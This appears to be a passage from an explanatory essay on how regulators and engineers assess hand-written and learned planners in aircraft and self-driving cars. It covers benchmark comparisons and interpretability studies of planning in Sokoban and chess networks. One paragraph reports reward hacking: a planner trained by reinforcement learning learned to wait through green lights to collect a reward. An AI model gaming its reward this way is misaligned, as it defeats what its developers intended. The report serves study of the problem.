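| 2 | The system can decide and act while a person oversees it and can override it | A network that taxis an aircraft while the pilots watch |
| 3 | The system decides and acts with little or no human intervention | A planner that flies a parcel to its destination |

The examples are invented, except for the cruise-level adviser, whose placement follows from the definitions. Level 3 is divided into 3A, where a person safeguards the system remotely, and 3B, where nobody does. A frozen planner could be at any level from 1 to 3, depending on what the aircraft does with the plans.

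These levels are becoming part of European law in several steps. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. A second notice would connect the general rules to the regulations for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was still moving towards those specific requirements.

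EASA also limits how serious a trained model's failure may be. Under the 2024 concept paper, it would initially accept supervised models only below level B and unsupervised ones only at level D. For some air-traffic systems, the paper is stricter than the draft of ED-324. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it doesn't currently allow continuous learning in certified operations. Developers may retrain a model offline and install the new version through a controlled change process.

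In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, so it would give developers guidance on two kinds of learned planner that NPA 2025-07 leaves out: those that learned by trial and error and those that act without supervision. The concept paper is only guidance, though, and does not create a legal route to approval.

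Garmin Autoland, the emergency system for incapacitated pilots, shows how much depends on whether a regulator counts a system as AI. EASA did not aim its 2023 roadmap or its 2024 concept paper at rule-based algorithms that authorities had already certified. If Garmin replaced Autoland's weighted scoring of runways with a frozen network that always chose the same runways as the scoring did, the aircraft would fly as before, but the function would contain machine learning and, with no pilot able to supervise it, would belong at Level 3. Garmin would need to supply evidence about training data and generalisation, and the rules proposed in NPA 2025-07 would not yet cover the system.

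Adding symbolic AI creates a similar boundary among hand-written planners. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the third issue, explains that EASA separates traditional programs, whose rules are all in the code, from systems in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from a body of knowledge. Remote Agent looks like the second kind because it has a general search engine and a separate model of the spacecraft. A search across a small grid is harder to classify, since its rules for moving are in the code but its map is data. EASA may therefore ask for extra evidence about some planners that have no trained parameters.

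### Pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI any operational authority in safety-critical settings. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the association's position that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. The association also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions, and fears that regulators will accept less control over a system because it is labelled "AI".

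EASA replies that it classifies systems by their authority, sets stricter requirements for critical uses, and initially limits how serious the consequences of failure may be. It also requires explanations that help operators recognise a system's limits and intervene. In its September paper, EASA added that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and means of recovery.

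The objection to giving machines authority does not depend on whether they learn. It would apply to Autoland, which decides by rules that engineers wrote, but not to a learned planner that only advised. The objection to opaque systems, however, is about the difference between a search and a network. EASA answers this objection only partly, because an explanation suitable for a pilot may not show how the network will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

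The worry about lower standards has some basis in the third issue of the concept paper. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to reduce the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would have to approve each case. Whether this lowers the standard depends on the measure, because the evidence about the component would be weaker but the expected number of accidents might fall.

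Pilots may not face the question of full authority for years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and projects Level 3B for 2050.

### Road vehicles and the safety case

Rules for road vehicles once described the behaviour that an automated system must show. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, contains a formula for cars that cut in. If the slower car ahead has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

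v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. For a difference of 10 metres per second, this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. An inspector can set up that situation on a test track, and it doesn't matter whether the braking decision comes from a search or a network.

Nobody can write such a formula for every situation in a city. Regulators have therefore moved towards the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, WP.29, for a vote scheduled for June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale.

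Industry standards had already taken this direction. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a short circuit that releases the brakes. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. For example, a delivery robot with no failed parts might cross the path of a child on a scooter because it predicted that the child would move at walking pace. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown hazardous ones. The standard covers poor planners, whether hand-written or learned.

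UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases for autonomous products. It specifies which topics a safety argument must address and leaves the design to developers, so a learned planner is acceptable if the argument for it is sound. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources that the ED-324 committee drew on.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 with requirements for the quality and origin of training data, for enforcing the limits of safe operation while the vehicle is running, and for evidence that the AI behaves safely across a representative range of conditions. The article gives two reasons why the standard is needed. The better one is that no engineer explicitly programmed the network's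 behaviour, so there is no source code to audit in the usual sense. The other, that machine learning breaks the assumption that the same inputs give the same outputs, is wrong for a typical frozen network.

In a safety case, the maker of a learned planner can present statistical evidence that would not fit a traditional chain from requirement to code. A safety case is also harder to assess than a measurement such as stopping distance, because the assessor has to judge whether a long argument has left out a type of street or pedestrian, or a way the planner could fail.

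### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, would cover a delivery robot on footpaths. It lets manufacturers assess many kinds of machine themselves, but they must involve an independent body for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for systems with such behaviour that are built into a machine to perform safety functions.

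The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The narrower, more natural reading covers only systems whose behaviour changes by itself after sale, which excludes a frozen planner. The wider reading covers any system whose behaviour developed through training. Its supporters can point to the regulation's preamble, where the legislators justify independent assessment by citing characteristics that include data dependency and opacity, both of which a frozen network has.

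The choice of reading matters only if the planner performs a safety function. If a separate scanner stops the robot whenever a person comes too close, this requirement may not apply to the planner under either reading. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A manufacturer could enforce this limit with an ordinary check on each path.

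### Inference in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system depends instead on whether the system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, so freezing a model does not take it outside the Act. The preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically, so a script with one stored route is clearly outside the definition.

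A search planner is harder to classify. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on the definition. They list search and optimisation among the logic-based techniques that can enable inference, but exclude systems based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a hand-written formula. The delivery robot's search closely resembles that program, because it uses a procedure written entirely by people to find a sequence of moves that nobody wrote down. If the chess example applies, the planner is outside the Act, but the guidelines are not binding, so a manufacturer could not be sure that a court would agree.

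The guidelines leave some doubt about whether even trained planners count as AI systems. They exclude certain models that speed up established optimisation methods, including models that supply learned approximations or search strategies. A network that only estimates which routes a conventional search should try first might therefore be excluded. If the network replaces the search and returns a route, it is much more clearly an AI system, although its maker could argue that it only approximates the old optimiser.

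Most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. In the Act as adopted in 2024, AI that is a safety component of a machine is high-risk if the machinery rules require an independent assessment. How "self-evolving" is interpreted can therefore affect a planner's status under both laws. In aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules, which it gives as the purpose of NPA 2025-07.

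### Four systems under each regime

The comparison below assumes that each system chooses a machine's route and that its choices affect safety. The aviation rows apply to aircraft, and the other rows apply to machines on the ground. The script has one stored route, and the search planner has no trained parameters.

| Regime | Script | Search planner | Frozen learned planner | Planner that keeps learning |
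|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, draft of issue 1 | Existing software standards | Existing software standards | Covered if supervised and at level C or below | Excluded |
| FAA roadmap | Conventional software | Conventional software | "Learned" AI, assessed before use | "Learning" AI, a research topic |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Outside | Outside | Covered at Levels 1 and 2, except after reinforcement learning | Not allowed in certified operations |
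| EASA, proposed Issue 03 | Outside | Covered if it counts as symbolic AI | Covered, including Level 3 and reinforcement learning | Change from NPA 2025-07 unclear |
| Road-vehicle safety case | Argument for the whole vehicle | Argument for the whole vehicle | The same, with evidence on data and training | The same, with evidence on every later change |
| EU Machinery Regulation, if it performs a safety function | No special rule for learning | No special rule for learning | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" | Independent assessment |
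| EU AI Act | Not an AI system | Probably not an AI system | AI system, with a possible exception for learned aids to optimisation | AI system |

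## Replacing the planning module in driving software

Self-driving software often runs perception, prediction, planning and control in a fixed order, as the delivery robot's loop does. The planner returns a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. Several public benchmarks let researchers change only the planner and measure how well the car drives.

### A rule-based planner

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe a planner called PDM-Closed that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route, takes their centre line and then does this:

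```
forecast  = every road user keeps its present speed and direction
proposals = 5 target speeds × 3 positions in the lane
for each proposal:
    drive = simulate(proposal, 4 seconds)
    score = rate(drive, forecast)
best = the proposal with the highest score
if best leads to a collision within 2 seconds:
    return emergency_brake
return best
```

The five target speeds run from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. The three positions are the centre line and one metre to either side of it. Each of the 15 proposals sets its acceleration by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula from 2000:

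dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* the safe gap and a the maximum acceleration. Engineers choose the exponent δ by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, v₀ is 15 m/s and s* is 15 metres. A car doing 10 m/s with a gap of 30 metres accelerates at 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 15 metres, the car brakes at 0.20 m/s².

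Cars don't follow trajectories exactly, so PDM-Closed runs each proposal through a copy of the steering controller and a simple model of the car before rating the result. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, give a complete formula for such a rating:

S = S_collision × S_road × S_direction × G_progress × (7·S_time + 5·S_progress + 2·S_comfort) / 14

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The first three terms penalise collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic, and G_progress penalises standing still. S_time is higher when the car would take longer to hit something.

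Suppose two proposals have no penalties. The first keeps the car's speed and scores 0.4 for time to collision, 1 for progress and 1 for comfort, for a total of 0.70. The second slows the car down and scores 1 for time to collision, 0.5 for progress and 1 for comfort, for a total of 0.82, so the car slows down. If the weight on time to collision were 2 instead of 7, the first would total 0.87 and the second 0.72, and the car would keep its speed.

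A reader can also find weaknesses in the formula. S_collision falls in proportion to how much the two vehicles overlap, so a predicted scrape barely lowers it. Mosaic separately rejects any trajectory with an at-fault collision predicted in the next two seconds, but this would not rule out a scrape predicted for later.

### Four places where learning can enter

Engineers can replace any of these steps with a trained network, or replace all of them at once:

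| What the network replaces | Still readable in code | Moves into the weights | A requirement that loses its trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost or score | The proposals, the simulation and the instruction to take the best score | How much a near miss counts against a delay | Never prefer a trajectory with a predicted collision to one without |
| The prediction of other road users | The proposals, the score and the required distances | What the program expects others to do | Allow for a pedestrian at the kerb stepping out |
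| The proposed trajectories | The checks and the score | Which manoeuvres the program considers | Pass a parked car whenever there is room |
| The whole mapping from sensors to trajectory | The input and output formats and the controller | Everything in between | Stop at a red light, and nearly every other driving rule |

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists three systems, NMP, P3 and MP3, that sample trajectories and select one with a learned cost. A learned cost is attractive because nobody has to choose numbers like 7, 5 and 2. But an engineer who wants to know how many seconds of delay such a system would incur to avoid a near miss has to find out by experiment.

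A learned prediction leaves more of the planner intact. The delivery robot's half-metre rule, for example, would still trace to a line of code, though the assumption behind a pedestrian's predicted position would not. PDM-Closed's assumption is crude, since it expects a turning car to carry straight on, but anyone can read it and work out when it will be wrong. The forecast is also useful. When Dauner and colleagues removed it, PDM-Closed's score in simulation fell from 92 to 86.

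Mosaic keeps the written check and score when a network supplies proposals. It uses them to choose between a trajectory from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive*, a mostly learned planner. If both trajectories fail the check, the car brakes hard. Le Large and colleagues counted 16 at-fault collisions in 1,118 simulated scenarios, compared with 25 for each planner alone. The check works on any trajectory, but it cannot supply a good manoeuvre that neither planner proposed. PDM-Closed has the same limitation, since it never changes lanes, but a reader can see this in its list of 15 proposals.

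End-to-end systems learn the whole mapping from sensor input to driving commands, which can remove the intermediate variables too. In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes camera images and returns one of 12 changes in acceleration and steering every tenth of a second. It has no variable called `traffic_light` from which a reviewer could start tracing the rule about red lights. Other end-to-end systems keep some readable stages. UniAD, from 2023, outputs detected objects, forecasts and a map of the road, although its learned planner uses the network's internal features to choose the trajectory.

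### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

The nuPlan benchmark uses 1,300 hours of recorded human driving. In an open-loop test, the recording plays back unchanged and the planner's trajectory never moves the car. The score depends on how closely that trajectory matches what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and earns points for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and avoiding collisions. An at-fault crash usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or follow the IDM formula and respond to the car (reactive traffic).

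Dauner and colleagues compared planners on 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, a set now known as Val14:

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Replay of the human drive | Recording | 100 | 94 | 80 |

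The planners that best predicted the human driver were among the worst at driving. A planner that takes a different but equally safe lane loses points in open-loop scoring but not in closed-loop scoring. A planner can also match the human driver closely on average and still make a small error that puts the car off the road. Dauner and colleagues found a conflict between the two scores even for IDM, where cutting the maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised the open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered the reactive closed-loop score from 77 to 54.

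Their hybrid planner came first out of 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It drove exactly as PDM-Closed did, because its network adjusted only the trajectory points more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car's controller ignored those points. The adjustments improved its open-loop score.

The result surprised researchers because many had justified learned planners by saying that rules generalise badly. But the result had limits, because PDM-Closed received a perfect description of its surroundings and rated its proposals with a formula much like the benchmark's own, and because the reactive traffic was unrealistically passive. In a later benchmark with more realistic reactive traffic, *nuPlan-R* (2025), the planners' ranking changed, particularly in difficult scenarios.

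### Learned planners since 2023

Researchers have since trained much stronger planners. Some use imitation learning, which trains a network to reproduce recorded human trajectories. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner that refines random noise step by step into a trajectory. FlowDrive uses a related method. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues instead trained a planner by reinforcement learning on 500 million simulated steps. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, copies of the same network control all the cars.

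The Val14 scores below come from Le Large and colleagues, except for CaRL's, which Jaeger and colleagues measured. InterPlan is a harder test with more interaction between vehicles.

| Planner | Method | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
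| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Learned and rule-based proposals, written check and score | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

The imitation planners lose several points when traffic reacts, because they learned from recordings in which traffic never reacted. CaRL loses less than one point. It also takes 14 milliseconds to choose an action, while PDM-Closed takes 104.

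The strongest purely learned result comes from the self-play policy that Xiong and colleagues trained before they added cameras. It scored 94.2 on Val14, above PDM-Closed in either kind of traffic, and 70.9 on InterPlan, far above Mosaic. The policy trained over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours, using no human trajectories. The best learned planner is now about level with the best hybrid on Val14 and well ahead on InterPlan, so planners that use rules no longer beat purely learned ones on these benchmarks.

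Hybrids make learned and rule-based planners harder to compare. Diffusion Planner's score in reactive traffic rises from about 82 to 92.9 when a rule-based stage refines its output, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that such scores may reflect the added module as well as the learned policy. Results can also be hard to reproduce. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the approach with public software did not reach that performance.

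### Seventeen planners behind one perception system

All the planners in these nuPlan comparisons are given the exact position of every other vehicle. *Look* tested planners on the noisier output of real perception software. It froze UniAD and replaced only its final plan with the output of 16 textbook planners, one at a time. Each planner received UniAD's objects, forecasts and road map, and returned six points to the same controller. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed drives and inserts extra cars.

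UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best of them scored 41.8. It finds a drivable path around obstacles with a search called hybrid A*, then adjusts the car's speed and steering by numerical optimisation.

The best textbook planner's advantage over UniAD's planner was largest with stationary and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the textbook planner. But the textbook planner did no better against cars that steered towards it, because the UniAD forecasts it used didn't include the turn.

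Swapping the planner also helps locate faults. UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception system, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so either the perception or the planning could be at fault.

The experiment covers only one end-to-end model, and an old one. WA-JEPA, a newer learned system, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, slightly more than the best textbook planner. The camera-based version of TerraTransfer++ scored 54.7, but on a different version of the test.

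### Failures peculiar to learned planners

An imitation planner can suffer from compounding error. Its training data come from people who mostly keep to the middle of their lane, so it has few examples of how to return there. Let d be the car's distance from the middle and e the small error that the planner adds at each step. A simple model is

d(t+1) = (1 + k) · d(t) + e,

where k is negative if the planner steers back and positive if it extends its own drift. Take an error of 1 centimetre at each step and ten steps a second. With k = −0.05, the car is 18 centimetres off after five seconds. With k = +0.05, it is 2.1 metres off and probably out of its lane. An open-loop test starts every prediction from the human driver's position, so it would show the same 1-centimetre error for both planners.

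PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner in Dauner and colleagues' comparison, 86, but scored only 50 and 54 in closed loop. In one scenario, it began extrapolating its own errors within half a second and eventually left the road. The hybrid planner gives a more controlled comparison. When its network could adjust only trajectory points more than two seconds ahead, the reactive closed-loop score was 92. When the network could also adjust the nearer points, which the controller uses, that score fell to 58, even though the open-loop score rose from 84 to 87.

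Learned planners can also rely on misleading cues. In recorded driving, a car that is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a network can predict well by continuing what the car was already doing. This works badly once the network is in control, because a network that only continues the car's past motion will never move a stationary car. Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open the car's last two seconds of movement as well as its current state. The open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but the reactive closed-loop score fell from 51 to 38. The harm almost disappeared when the network also received the centre line of its lane. Other developers hide the car's own state from the network during some of its training, or delete the car in front, so that the network cannot depend on either (*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) gives two examples).

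A planner can score highly on the NAVSIM benchmark without reacting to the cars around it. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested a planner that scored 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 without them. When it was retrained to replace the cameras with stored impressions of earlier drives at the same location, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic, it scored 91.1. This doesn't prove that the original planner ignored traffic, because the retrained version had learned to drive cautiously without seeing it. The same substitution lowered the score much more on two fully closed-loop benchmarks.

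A network trained by reinforcement learning may find a way to collect rewards that its developers did not intend. Jaeger and colleagues trained planners with an older reward function that continuously rewarded the car for standing still at a red light. Some planners learned to wait through the green light as well, to collect the reward for the next red one. Every term of the function was readable, but none called for waiting at green, so certifiers cannot treat a readable reward function as a specification of the trained planner's behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the older reward with one based on the share of the route completed, which has a fixed total, so the car gains nothing by waiting.

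### What Waymo, Wayve and Tesla say they use

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model whose decoder predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the car. The model's components exchange learned numerical representations, but it also outputs readable ones, such as objects and road layout, which help Waymo validate the model's decisions. The car runs smaller models trained to imitate the large one, and a separate layer verifies their trajectories.

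Accounts of that layer differ. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques including reinforcement learning. A Reuters story published by TimesLIVE, *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026), describes a more conventional, rules-based approach alongside Waymo's end-to-end AI. Both descriptions could be accurate if the layer combines written limits with learned judgments, in which case only the written part of the check would be readable.

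Wayve, a London company, uses end-to-end learning to turn sensor data into driving decisions. According to TimesLIVE, its system also produces a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice-president of AI, argues that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unforeseen situations. Nissan, which plans to use the system in Japan, is still assessing its approach to safety. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* reports that Wayve is combining its software with Qualcomm's separate active safety software for driver assistance. In September 2026, Wayve (2026) announced supervised rides with Uber in London.

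Tesla replaced its older planning code with an end-to-end system a few years ago. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. This difficulty is a particular argument against written cost functions, because a formula like Mosaic's has to give each value a number. The article also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo, which has published research on a model that maps camera data directly to trajectories.

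Waymo mainly criticizes its competitors for leaving out the check. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo, Wayve and Tesla each have a commercial interest in their own arguments, and outsiders cannot compare their descriptions with the software in the cars.

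### The same call graph with a different selection rule

A call graph shows which parts of a program call which others. In Look's experiment, the call graph above the planner was the same for UniAD's planner and all 16 replacements. Perception ran, a planner returned six points, and the controller followed them. With a learned cost, even the call graph inside the planner can stay the same. The program still builds its proposals, simulates them, calls `rate` on each one and picks the one with the highest score. Only the body of `rate` changes, from a formula with the weights 7, 5 and 2 to a network with perhaps millions of weights.

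In one of Look's scenarios, a stationary car is 20 metres ahead. The best textbook planner passes it on the left, and an engineer can find out why by checking which grid cells the car blocks and the costs of the remaining paths. UniAD's planner drives into the car after four seconds. An engineer who inspects every number in its network will find no rule for when to go around a stationary car.

Adding a network to the program does not always have this effect. The hybrid that won the nuPlan challenge contained one, but the controller never used the points that the network had changed. The car's movements therefore depended entirely on PDM-Closed's written rules. An engineer cannot tell from the call graph alone whether the rule that selects a car's actions is still readable, and has to trace the data from the trained weights to the steering.

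## Detecting planning that the source code does not show

The code that runs a trained planner looks much like the code that runs an image classifier, so you can't tell from reading it whether the network plans. If the network does plan, it does so through the way its parameters combine the numbers passing through it.

A network could reproduce the shortest routes across the sixteen-cell yard in at least two ways. One is to store a compressed version of the route table during training. Researchers call this amortised planning, because the search happens in advance and the network reuses the results.

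The network might instead work out each route when it receives the map. If each layer lets every cell combine its numbers with those of its four neighbours, the first layer can mark the cells one move from the goal, the second can mark those two moves away, and so on. This amounts to breadth-first search by multiplication and addition. The yard's six-move route would take six such layers, or three if the network worked from both ends. Stored answers are likely to be wrong for yards unlike the training data. A layer-by-layer search may work on those yards, but it will fail once a route is too long for the number of layers.

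Researchers disagree about how much a network must do to count as planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. It says a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict the network's future actions from its internal state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. To count as searching, the network must also generate several possible plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

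### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play by reinforcement learning, without giving them the rules of the game or a search procedure. Their best-known network has three layers with a grid-shaped memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the standard test levels.

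Guez and colleagues asked how to describe a network that had learned to emulate planning almost perfectly, and decided to judge it by its behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. A network trained on only 10,000 levels did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, so it had not just memorised solutions. Forcing the networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start raised their success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler recurrent network.

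A lookup table would not benefit from waiting, since its answer is ready at once. But a collection of rules of thumb might need several passes to settle, so it could also improve with waiting. To rule out this explanation, researchers had to examine the system's internal workings.

Bush and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict something from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). For each square of the board, one of their probes predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It had 160 parameters and received only that square's activations. Probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the successful probes were not working out the moves from the layout on their own.

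Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one because a wall blocked the short route. When the player had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

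A probe can find information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built 400 levels, half to test the player's route and half to test a box's. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the researchers edited the activations as the network played. If g is the list of activations at a square and w is the direction in which the probe reads, for example, "no box will leave this square", the edit is

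g′ = g + w.

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network then completed the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using probes with random parameters.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
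| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control matters because almost any disturbance might push the player off the short route, and some random edits did. The trained edits succeeded much more often, even though they specified only the start of the long route and the network had to produce the rest.

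Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% counting any new direction that did not obviously ruin the level. Their probe for the player's movements also predicted well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. The activations contained the player's future path, but the network's moves depended mainly on the paths of the boxes.

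The researchers also explained why the player often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they instead replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps, the player's next 30 moves stayed the same in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circles therefore gave the network extra passes before it pushed a box, and were not navigation errors. Its decoded plans improved 60% faster during circles than at other times.

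In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no number representing the value of each candidate plan, and the levels where extra time helped were not those where a standard search algorithm had to examine the most positions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the same network's weights and found a mechanism that meets much of the 2024 definition of search.

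The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right, and other channels represent the other directions. The weights between channels extend a path by copying high numbers from each square to the next. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions both have high numbers on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

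When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from one move to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The network was trained only on levels of 10 by 10 squares, but after the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level, which memorized answers could hardly explain. Four networks trained separately from different random starts had the same kinds of weights.

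### Chess with and without search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a network suggests moves and a conventional program searches through their consequences. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers, receives one position and returns a probability for every legal move. Used this way, it plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

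Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network Leela solved and a weaker network did not, and asked whether Leela's first move depended on information about the third, counting both sides' moves. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook checkmates on h4. A player who saw only the first move would see White giving away a knight.

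Their main method is activation patching. The researchers change one detail of a puzzle, such as removing a pawn, so that the correct first move no longer works. They run the network on both versions, then run it again on the original while copying in the activations for one square from the altered version. If the network's confidence in the original correct move drops sharply, that square held information the network needed.

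Because each square of the board has its own activations, the researchers could test the squares separately. Copying in the activations for the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

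Leela is a transformer, and it moves information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often moved information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero had a far larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

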